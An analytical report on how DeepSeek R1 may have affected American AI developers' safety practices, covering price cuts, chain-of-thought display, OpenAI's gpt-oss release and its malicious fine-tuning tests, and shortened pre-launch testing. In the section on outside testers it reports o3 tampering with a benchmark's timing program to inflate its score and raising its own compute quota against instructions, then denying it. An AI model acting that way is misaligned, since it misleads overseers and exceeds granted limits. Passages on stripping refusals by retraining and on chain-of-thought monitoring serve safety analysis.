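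The same mix of causes appeared in 2026. In June, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering price cuts because it expected Anthropic to cut its own prices. In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest new model, by roughly 80%, three weeks after launch. OpenAI attributed the cut to efficiency, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) added that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure.

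### Reasoning models for free

Until late January 2025, people had to pay to use a reasoning model in ChatGPT or in Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. Microsoft dropped its charge first. On 29 January, two days after Nvidia's crash, the head of Microsoft AI, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that Copilot's Think Deeper feature, which runs o1, was free for everyone. It had been a paid experiment since October, according to the technology site Thurrott (2025). TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot just gave you ChatGPT’s second best reasoning model for free* (2025) reported that users soon ran into limits, which Microsoft had raised by the next day. On 25 February Microsoft began to offer unlimited use. OpenAI made o3-mini the first reasoning model in the free version of ChatGPT.

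The timing fits a reaction to DeepSeek, but the direct evidence is thin. Neither OpenAI's launch post nor Microsoft's *Announcing Free, Unlimited Access to Think Deeper and Voice* mentions DeepSeek. The newsletter The AI Corner reports that Altman later credited DeepSeek with two smart product choices, a generous free tier and a visible chain of thought, but denied that R1 had been a big research update for OpenAI. His praise is only weak evidence that OpenAI copied those choices. Microsoft had another reason to make Think Deeper free. It was adding R1 to its own cloud and to some Windows PCs, as MSPoweruser's *Copilot's Think Deeper, now free for everyone, is getting internet access* notes, and charging for o1 would have been awkward when a comparable model was free elsewhere.

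OpenAI and Microsoft had put their reasoning models behind a subscription mainly to earn money and ration computing power, not to prevent misuse. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which o3-mini had satisfied, did not distinguish between free and paying users. Microsoft reserved the right to interrupt access if it detected misuse. Free access made these models available to many more people, some of them malicious, but neither company removed a safeguard to offer it.

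### What OpenAI showed of the chain of thought

When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the original. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists user experience, competitive advantage and safety monitoring as factors in the decision.

OpenAI hoped to use the chain of thought for safety monitoring, reading it for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. This works only if the model writes its reasoning freely. If the company trained the reasoning to look acceptable, the model might learn to leave out incriminating thoughts without behaving any better. OpenAI therefore said it could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or please users, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered text that would result.

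In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean preventing distillation. He objected that developers would no longer be able to see how the model had handled their prompts.

In a public Q&A on 31 January 2025, Altman said that because of DeepSeek, OpenAI might reveal more of its models' reasoning. Kevin Weil promised "a bunch more" very soon, but warned that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation". Both remarks are in Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch article.

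On 6 February OpenAI began to show free and paying users of o3-mini a more detailed version of the model's reasoning. TechCrunch's *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model’s thought process* (2025) attributed the change to pressure from rivals including DeepSeek. OpenAI's chief executive had named DeepSeek a week earlier, and the new display imitated a feature of R1. These facts are much better evidence of DeepSeek's influence than timing alone.

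OpenAI still withheld the raw chains of thought (CoTs). Mezha's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) quotes a post by OpenAI researcher Noam Brown: "These aren't the raw CoTs but it's a big step closer." OpenAI said the model now reviewed its raw reasoning, removed unsafe content and simplified complicated ideas before users saw anything. It could also translate the reasoning into the user's language. TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* reports that some users complained they were still getting a summary.

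The change did little to weaken safeguards. OpenAI could still monitor the raw reasoning, and nothing it published suggests that it had begun training the model to make that reasoning look good. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) still described such monitoring as potentially far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. A longer account of the reasoning gives harmful details more chances to get past the filter, and OpenAI relied on the model to filter its own reasoning, but this risk seems small compared with the risk from the answers themselves.

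Weil's warning suggests that OpenAI kept its models' reasoning secret partly for commercial reasons. He cited distillation, not monitoring, as the reason to hold back. If OpenAI had stopped worrying about copying, it would have had only the safety argument for resisting customer demand.

### How lower prices could lower safety

Cheaper models could still make AI less safe indirectly. The most familiar argument is that lower prices reduce profit margins and so leave less money for safety work, but it is uncertain whether margins shrank. The investment firm a16z argues that open models reduced margins by letting many companies sell the same model, but Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking margins explained the fall in prices. If OpenAI's account of the o3 price cut is right, the cost of running the model also fell, so its margin may not have changed much. OpenAI and Anthropic also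 paid for research largely with investors' money, so a thinner margin on one model would not automatically shrink a testing budget. The claim that lower prices led either company to spend less on safety is conjecture.

Price cuts could also affect safety testing by attracting more use, because a company short of chips might give them to paying customers instead of its safety testers. Taboga reports that use of both open and closed models grew in the eighteen months after R1 and that demand for AI chips did not fall, so chips were probably still scarce. No published evidence shows that safety testers lost chips as a result. Cheaper inference also makes some tests cheaper. If each of the 10,080 prompts in the Spanish universities' test of o3-mini had produced 2,000 tokens of output, the answers would have cost about $89 at o3-mini's price and $1,210 at o1's. A test of this kind is more likely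 to be limited by the time before launch and the number of people available to check the answers.

A company under pressure to lower prices could also scale back the filters and monitoring that run alongside a model, since these use computing power on every request. OpenAI's assurance that o3 was the "same exact model" would not rule this out, because a filter can be separate from the model. This too is conjecture, and outsiders would find such cutbacks hard to detect.

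The evidence is strongest for wider access, at least for the first step, because Microsoft and OpenAI did give free users access to reasoning models. Whether more misuse followed is unknown. Price was never much of a barrier for someone who wanted a few dangerous answers, because a million output tokens from o1 cost $60. Price matters more for misuse in bulk. A million fake comments of 200 tokens each would have cost $12,000 with o1 and $880 with o3-mini, counting only the visible text. With R1 they would have cost $438, and someone who downloaded the weights could have produced them without a company monitoring the use. For that kind of abuse, R1 itself probably widened access more than the American response did.

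## OpenAI's return to open weights

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI could reverse its earlier price cuts and its decision to show more reasoning because it ran those models on servers it controlled, but it gave up that control over gpt-oss by releasing the weights. Altman said publicly that Chinese open models had influenced the decision, so the release has a more direct link to DeepSeek than OpenAI's launch dates or prices do.

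### Why a release cannot be undone

A company that runs a model on its own servers can still filter requests, look for signs of abuse, close accounts or withdraw the model after launch. None of this works on a copy that someone else has downloaded. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the models to cause harm, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

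Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is the main safeguard that stays with the weights, and it is easy to remove. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff removed it from gpt-oss by training the model further and rewarding it for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the method can leave scores on general science questions intact. Other people had already published "uncensored" versions of the smaller R1 models.

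Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less knowledge to recover. OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological texts and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the larger datasets. The two models did about equally well on biology, so halving the data, at least, had no measurable effect.

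### From "the wrong side of history" to gpt-oss

Altman first raised the possibility of open weights in the public Q&A of 31 January 2025, where he also promised to show more of the models' reasoning. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on "The Wrong Side of History"*, a Reddit user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights and publishing some research. Altman said the company was discussing it and added, "i personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". He said not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was "not our current highest priority".

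Altman did not mention DeepSeek when he said OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history", and neither did the question he was answering. The headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) connects the remark to the "DeepSeek shock", but the article shows that Altman discussed DeepSeek in reply to a different user, who had asked whether it changed his plans for future models. He answered that OpenAI would produce better models but "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", and did not mention weights. The "wrong side of history" remark alone is therefore fairly weak evidence of R1's influence.

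Releasing an open-weight model was a low priority for OpenAI in January, but on 31 March Altman announced that the company would publish an open-weight reasoning model within the year, according to ActuIA. He postponed it in June, citing an unexpected technical breakthrough that needed more time. On 11 July, days before the new launch date, he postponed it again, explaining that "we need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" (quoted in Gizmodo). Aidan Clark, who led the research, explained the extra care in a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025): "This one can't be deprecated." The second postponement delayed the release by about three weeks.

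OpenAI's biological tests compare gpt-oss with Kimi K2, a strong open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on the same day as Altman's post, so at least some of that testing took place after the postponement. This supports Altman's account, although safety is a convenient reason to give for a delay and OpenAI might have wanted time to improve its own model. OpenAI added weeks of testing just as its Chinese competitors were catching up, which is the opposite of what the race model predicts.

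Altman gave the clearest statement of OpenAI's motive in August, after the release. According to NDTV, which relayed CNBC's report of a media briefing, he said that if OpenAI had not acted, the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models". He called this "a factor in our decision, for sure" and added, "Wasn't the only one, but that loomed large."

Altman took part in the decision and cited competition from Chinese models as a reason for it, which is the best evidence short of internal documents. He didn't single out DeepSeek, though the reports do. NDTV also names Kimi K2, but that model cannot have influenced an announcement made in March. R1 was by far the best-known Chinese open model at that point, so Altman was very probably referring largely to it.

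His statement should still be discounted somewhat, because OpenAI was presenting gpt-oss as a patriotic product. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) promised that American open models would help expand "democratic AI rails". There were other motives too. Axios' *How OpenAI's open models counter China* (2025) mentions customers who wanted lower costs and more privacy, and says that Meta's "refocusing" of its open-source work had added to worries about Chinese dominance. The answer in January also suggests that OpenAI's staff were already arguing about the question, perhaps since before R1. R1 seems to have moved OpenAI from debating an open model to releasing one, or at least to have brought the release forward.

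OpenAI also reversed its position on hiding its models' reasoning. In February it had refused to show o3-mini's raw chain of thought, partly because competitors could train on it, but the gpt-oss models show theirs in full. OpenAI says it did not directly optimise this reasoning, so that developers can monitor it for misbehaviour. It advises developers not to show the reasoning to users unfiltered.

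### How OpenAI tested the worst case

Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then measured the result, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. Developers had usually judged an open model's safety by how often it refused harmful requests, but that is a poor measure when anyone can remove the refusals.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at most several million dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they retrained a nearly final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software, which is probably better than anything a real attacker would have.

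For biology, OpenAI's researchers first removed gpt-oss's refusals, then trained it to search the web while working on biological problems. Some of the training data came from public collections and some from specialists. In early experiments, the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers had o3 insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

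OpenAI compared the result with o3 and three Chinese open models: R1-0528 (a May 2025 update of R1), Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The table combines these findings with the expert scores in the model card.

| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Retrained gpt-oss against Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above | No clear difference |
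| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | Below | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | 54% | Below | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Clearly above all three |

The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the know-how questions but scored below it on the other three tests. The comparison matters because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. The retrained model did about as well as o3 on these tests and roughly 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web access.

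The retraining achieved little in cybersecurity. The team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and tested it on a separate professional-level set. It scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original model was small enough to be due to chance. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking itself. An attacker could try again, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per exercise. That might be practical for someone searching public code for weaknesses, but much less so for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

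OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High capability threshold in either area. The test is much more demanding than counting refusals, and OpenAI deserves credit for it. But it measured what OpenAI could get out of the model in mid-2025, with fairly basic tools and small specialist datasets, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. The weights will still be available when retraining methods improve, and nobody will be able to undo the release.

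### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that measures dangerous capabilities in AI models, to review its method. OpenAI later said it had not asked them to repeat the fine-tuning because the work needed so many resources. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers labelled most urgent. It made substantial changes in response, such as adding training data on faulty laboratory procedures and creating the test based on unpublished procedures.

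METR contributed 17 of the recommendations. According to its own account (METR, 2025), OpenAI accepted only proposals that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days. An earlier version of the rules had also invited proposals for safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, so its participation is not an endorsement of the release.

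METR's main unresolved complaint was about the threshold for calling a model High. It had asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that the decision was "holistic". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but would not share them, its reasons for them or how it had recorded them. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

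Outsiders can check how OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous, but not what level of danger would have led the company to cancel the release. This is the most serious gap in the process because nobody can recall the model once it is released.

### Does a Chinese equivalent make release safe?

OpenAI made two arguments for releasing gpt-oss. The first was that the model was below OpenAI's High capability threshold. The second was that the Chinese open models were nearly as capable, so one more would give attackers little they did not already have. Wallace and colleagues say they gave this comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could not intervene after release.

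The argument that gpt-oss adds little risk beyond existing open models is sound but limited. Someone who can download Kimi K2 gains nothing from a second model with the same abilities. For its comparison, OpenAI also retrained gpt-oss and gave it web access but did not retrain the Chinese models. With the same treatment, they would probably have scored higher, and the extra risk from gpt-oss would have looked smaller.

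OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology rests largely on comparisons with Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which only OpenAI made. Both models appeared after SecureBio had finished its work. OpenAI had at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found the retrained gpt-oss generally ahead of that model. The claim would therefore have been harder to defend if gpt-oss had launched in mid-July as planned. On the unpublished laboratory procedures, whose answers are least likely to be in a model's training data, gpt-oss was clearly ahead of all three Chinese models.

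Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and even compressed to the same 4.25 bits per parameter, its weights would take up about 356 gigabytes and need five such chips. If two models have equal biology scores, the one that needs a fifth of the hardware is more useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors they did not measure.

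The more serious problem is that every developer can make the same argument in turn. Suppose that a dangerous level of ability lies 20 points above the best open model, and that each new release beats the last by 4 points, about the lead SecureBio found over R1-0528. The fifth release would reach the dangerous level, even though each developer could truthfully say that it had added very little. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss, so it did not need the clause in its Preparedness Framework that allows weaker safeguards when a rival has released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

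On the other hand, if businesses chose gpt-oss over R1, ordinary users might well have ended up with safer products. DeepSeek itself rated the bare R1 model's safety as only moderate, while gpt-oss scored close to o4-mini on most of OpenAI's tests of harmful content and jailbreaks. It was worse than o4-mini at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Safer products would not stop determined attackers, who can choose any model they like.

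By the definition used for these cases, OpenAI gave up safeguards with gpt-oss. It released a model close to o4-mini in ability, but could not limit access to it, monitor its use or withdraw it, as it could with o4-mini. R1 was very probably one of the reasons, which makes gpt-oss a case of competitive safety erosion. The erosion was mild because OpenAI delayed the launch to run more tests, devised a stricter test than developers normally used, and held back its most capable models. The harm it accepted was probably small in 2025. The precedent could matter more, because OpenAI will find it harder to refuse the next release if Chinese models are better by then.

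### American companies that hosted R1

Some US companies responded to R1 much faster, by offering it themselves. Microsoft added it to its cloud on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek published the weights, and Amazon followed a day later. The search company Perplexity built R1 into its product that month. To estimate what R1 could do with web access, Wallace and colleagues later used Perplexity's research assistant, which they believed ran on R1.

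Microsoft claimed the most thorough safety review, with "rigorous red teaming" and automated tests of the model's behaviour. Its announcement gave no results, and it had at most nine days for this work after the model's release. Arrieta and colleagues needed nine days for a single automated test of o3-mini. Amazon put more of the responsibility on customers and recommended that they add its filtering product, Guardrails.

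Attackers could already download R1, so hosting it did not make it more available to them. A customer who used it through Microsoft's filters was probably safer than one who ran the weights without them. But after a very short review, large American suppliers were now putting their names to a model whose training they had not supervised. Neither company published what it would have required of an American model, so it is unknown whether they lowered their usual standards.

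Perplexity published R1-1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek R1 that Wallace and colleagues cite among the "uncensored" models already in circulation. Perplexity's stated aim was to remove Chinese political censorship, not to make the model help with weapons. The release still shows how quickly another company can retrain an open model to remove restrictions its developer had built in.

### Meta, Nvidia and the letter of July 2026

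R1 does not seem to have pushed the whole US industry towards open weights. Meta had been the best-known American publisher of open models, with its Llama series, but it released Muse Spark as a proprietary model in April 2026. It returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. OpenAI and Meta therefore moved in opposite directions for part of the eighteen months after R1. Meta was less exposed to R1 than OpenAI, which might explain the difference, but two companies are too few to tell.

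Another reason Nvidia is a poor test of R1's influence is that it published Nemotron models with open weights both before and after R1 came out. Nvidia sells the chips other companies use to run these models, so it has its own reasons to want them widely used.

By the summer of 2026 most of the industry was publicly defending open weights. On 24 July a group of companies published a letter to US policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It had 25 signatories on publication, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, according to Noqta's *Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta Sign Open-Weights Letter as Washington Weighs Restrictions* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI. Google and Amazon also appear in the August version, but Anthropic does not.

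The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Its signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that many independent researchers will find faults that one company would miss.

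The argument about defenders is the strongest of these, at least for cybersecurity, where the same skill is used to find weaknesses and repair them. The comparison with open-source software is less convincing. When researchers find a fault in an open-source program, its maintainers publish a fix and users install it. When they find that a model helps people make weapons, the developer can publish a safer version, but people who want weapons will keep the old one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. That may be right for a hospital that wants to keep its data on its own computers, but it does not address the concern about misuse.

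The letter also defends distillation as a normal way to improve models, but objects to "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". OpenAI signed it, although eighteen months earlier Kevin Weil had given distillation as the reason not to show o3-mini's full reasoning.

The letter is weak evidence about R1. It mentions neither DeepSeek nor China, and it appeared during a dispute over a possible US ban on Chinese models. When journalists asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about the ban the day before the letter came out, he avoided opposing it outright but said that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026). Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, so they would have had a commercial reason to sign even if DeepSeek had never released anything.

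## Shorter safety testing at OpenAI and late safety reports at Google

OpenAI held back gpt-oss in the summer of 2025 to run more safety tests, but that spring people who tested its closed models had complained that it was doing less safety testing. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its newest models from months to days. Five days later Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the public had been using for three weeks. The shorter testing and the late model card are the strongest signs that American developers became less careful after R1, but much of what critics objected to had already happened in 2024.

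### What OpenAI's testers complained about

Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing for a story published on 12 April, which Goldbach (2025) reproduces in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. Her sources said that staff and outside groups now had only days to evaluate a new model. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI hoped to release the following week, and a person testing it called the new pace "reckless". Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and one of them recalled that some dangerous capabilities came to light only two months in.

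Two other complaints were about OpenAI's testing methods. OpenAI had promised to train its models further on specialist data and test these customised versions, as it later did with gpt-oss. According to Criddle, OpenAI had done this only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. It had never reported how o1 or o3-mini would score after such training. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company might be underestimating the worst risks of its models as a result.

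The other complaint was about checkpoints, the intermediate versions that a company saves while training a model. OpenAI ran some of its safety tests on checkpoints and then improved the model before launch, so the public received a version that had not gone through those tests. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called this bad practice.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster, that there was no agreed method for testing customised versions, and that the checkpoints it tested were "basically identical" to the models it launched. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

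Automation justifies spending less time on tests that OpenAI already has. A computer can put thousands of known questions to a new model overnight, so those tests don't need six months. GPT-4's testers spent much of their time in 2022 working out what to look for. But automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought of yet, and the GPT-4 tester was recalling the discovery of one.

Short tests also tend to make a model look safer than it is, because testers can only measure what they manage to get the model to do. With more days they write better prompts, repair faulty tools and read more of the model's attempts, and the scores usually go up. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges in its system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini that its results are a lower bound for this reason. The error could change the rating of a model close to a danger threshold, and OpenAI still considered its models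 close to the High threshold in biology.

### Where DeepSeek entered the story

Criddle's sources blamed "competitive pressures". She names Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as rivals but does not mention DeepSeek.

Some later retellings of the Financial Times report added DeepSeek to the competitors it had named. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, mentions competition from "new Chinese entrants such as DeepSeek". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* also gives DeepSeek as an example of the new competition, directly after a sentence about the Financial Times's disclosures, so a reader could easily take both for the newspaper's findings. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*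 keep to the three competitors originally named. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, names no competitors.

City AM also exaggerates by reporting that researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons, whereas Criddle's complaint was about customised versions of its models. OpenAI's system card for o3, published five days after her story, reports four sets of biology tests, including 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio.

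R1 could well have added to the pressure Criddle's sources described. She introduces her list with "such as", so it may be incomplete, and Altman had publicly promised in January to bring releases forward because of DeepSeek. But DeepSeek had been the biggest story in the industry less than three months earlier, so Criddle would have had good reason to include it if her sources had mentioned it. Anyone who cites the Financial Times as evidence that DeepSeek made OpenAI cut its testing is probably relying on a retelling.

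### How long outside testers had

OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini on 16 April. METR's evaluation of the two models "spanned 15 days", according to the system card. That is longer than the "less than a week" in the Financial Times story, but both accounts can be true, because Criddle's sources were talking about some testers and METR was only one group. OpenAI does not say how long the other testers had. They included the security company Pattern Labs, the AI safety institutes of the US and British governments, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

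METR found a serious fault in o3 within fifteen days. One task was to make a calculation run faster on a chip. In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 instead tampered with the program that measured the speed, which gave it an implausibly high score. Apollo found that o3 raised its own computing quota from 100 to 500 credits after being told not to change it, then denied having done so to an administrator. METR's testing was less able to rule out other faults. METR noticed no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but such behaviour would not necessarily show in the model's outputs.

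The same document partly confirms the complaint about checkpoints. METR evaluated earlier checkpoints of both models. OpenAI says outside assessors also received the versions it intended to launch, and that it ran a last round of automated tests on those versions itself. So at least some of the slower testing, in which people look for new problems, took place on versions the public never used.

Was this shorter than before R1? miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that companies and testers have disclosed. The author used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, for the research and checked only part of the results, so the list is a rough guide, though its figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 match OpenAI's system cards. These are the entries for OpenAI's models, with the Financial Times figure for GPT-4:

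| Model | Launch | Testers | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various | 6 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside red teamers | About 2.5 months |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
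| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR's rows are the fairest comparison because the tester stays the same. METR had six days to test o1-preview and longer for every later model in the table. The drop from months to days had therefore happened by September 2024, four months before R1. The figures before and after the drop are not directly comparable, though, because the first two rows describe a broad group of people attacking the model, while METR's rows describe a single specialist evaluation.

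One organisation's access is weak evidence of how much time OpenAI gave its own staff, who may have been among Criddle's eight sources. There was a precedent for hurried internal testing too. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported on the tests of GPT-4o, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May. Three people said that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began. The testers completed them all in one week.

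A member of the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the newspaper that a week had been enough but that the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed, and it had agreed with management to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. OpenAI also said it had committed to allowing more time in future. If Criddle's sources are right, it did not keep that promise for o3, but it was already letting launch dates determine the length of its tests at least eight months before R1.

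The launch schedule for o3 does not suggest that R1 hurried the release either. In December 2024 Altman had promised the full o3 shortly after o3-mini, but it arrived 75 days later. OpenAI had months between announcing o3 and launching it, yet some testers had less than a week. The company may have kept improving o3 until late in the schedule and left testers only the remaining time. That would be consistent with the use of checkpoints, the only versions testers can have while training continues.

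Complaints about method also predate R1. OpenAI had left out results for a customised o1 before DeepSeek's release. The blogger thezvi objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the safety data OpenAI published for o1 did not describe the model it had released. The government institutes US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned in their report on a pre-deployment version of o1 that an updated version might give different results.

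OpenAI may also have tested less thoroughly for internal reasons. Its Superalignment team, which worked on risks from far more capable systems, broke up after both of its leaders resigned in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded a second team that October when its head, Miles Brundage, left, and the Preparedness team lost two heads between July 2024 and April 2025. This much turnover could weaken testing even without competition, though competition may have been one reason people left.

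One reduction in testing does date from the weeks after R1. In the system card for GPT-4.5, published on 27 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) explains that it did not have people attack the new model directly. It reused prompts that red teamers had devised against o3-mini and deep research, on the grounds that these were still hard enough to be informative:

| Prompts from the attacks on | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o1 |
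|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 51% | 50% | 63% |
| Deep research | 46% | 40% | 68% |

The percentages are the share of answers that were not unsafe. GPT-4.5 did slightly better than GPT-4o and much worse than o1. Reusing prompts allows a fair comparison between models, but it cannot reveal weaknesses unique to GPT-4.5, because nobody looked for them. The reuse of prompts is the best documentary support for the claim that OpenAI's tests had become less thorough. The system card does not link the decision to DeepSeek, and OpenAI used human red teamers again to test the image abilities of o3 and o4-mini.

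### GPT-4.1 without a system card

On 14 April 2025, three days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The model was better than GPT-4o at coding and following instructions. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate card.

OpenAI had not followed that rule six weeks earlier, when it also called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model" but published a full system card on launch day. It described deep research as a frontier system, yet published its card about three weeks late. Whether OpenAI considered a model frontier therefore does not explain which models got a card on time.

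OpenAI can reasonably argue that releasing a model adds little risk if it is weaker at dangerous tasks than others the company has already tested and sold, and that a long report would mostly repeat known results. But outsiders need at least a few scores to check that the model is weaker. If OpenAI had grounds for that claim, it must have had some scores, and publishing a page of them would have been enough.

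OpenAI had also been late with safety reporting before R1. It launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 but didn't publish the system card until August. The card describes red teaming that continued until late June, so OpenAI could not have finished the card by launch. This delay of almost three months was more serious than the missing card for GPT-4.1 because GPT-4o was OpenAI's flagship model.

OpenAI gave no sign that DeepSeek influenced its decision to release GPT-4.1 without a system card. Writing up completed tests takes staff time but need not delay a launch, so a company hurrying to match a rival gains little by omitting the report. It gains more if its testing is incomplete, because omitting the report also hides that. Nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-4.1. As Adler pointed out at the time, each company decides whether and when to publish a system card.

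### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and many people considered it the most capable model then available. Google published the model card 22 days later, on 16 April.

Google said the release had been experimental. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google releases experimental versions to collect feedback and would publish the card once the model was generally available. She said Google had already tested the model for safety, and described the faster pace of launches as a deliberate effort to keep up with a fast-moving industry.

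Within days of launching Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, Google opened it to anyone with a free account. The label would be a good defence for reporting late if the trial had been limited to a few hundred selected users. But a person looking for help with a weapon can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one, so the label postpones the date on which Google considers itself obliged to report without reducing that risk.

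The card itself also disappointed specialists. It was only a few pages long and left out results under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on testing for dangerous capabilities. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, complained to TechCrunch that the card gave outsiders too little information to tell whether Google was keeping its public promises.

In July 2023, Google and other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety testing and transparency, including a promise to publish reports on significant new models. These commitments were to apply until similar regulation came into force, according to the Sun Journal. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they assess the risks of their most advanced models and how outsiders, including governments, are involved.

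In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament and peers accused Google of breaking the Seoul promise, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to commit to dates for its safety reports, and to say which outside bodies had tested each model and when. Google said it was keeping its commitments. It also confirmed to Time that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute only after the public release.

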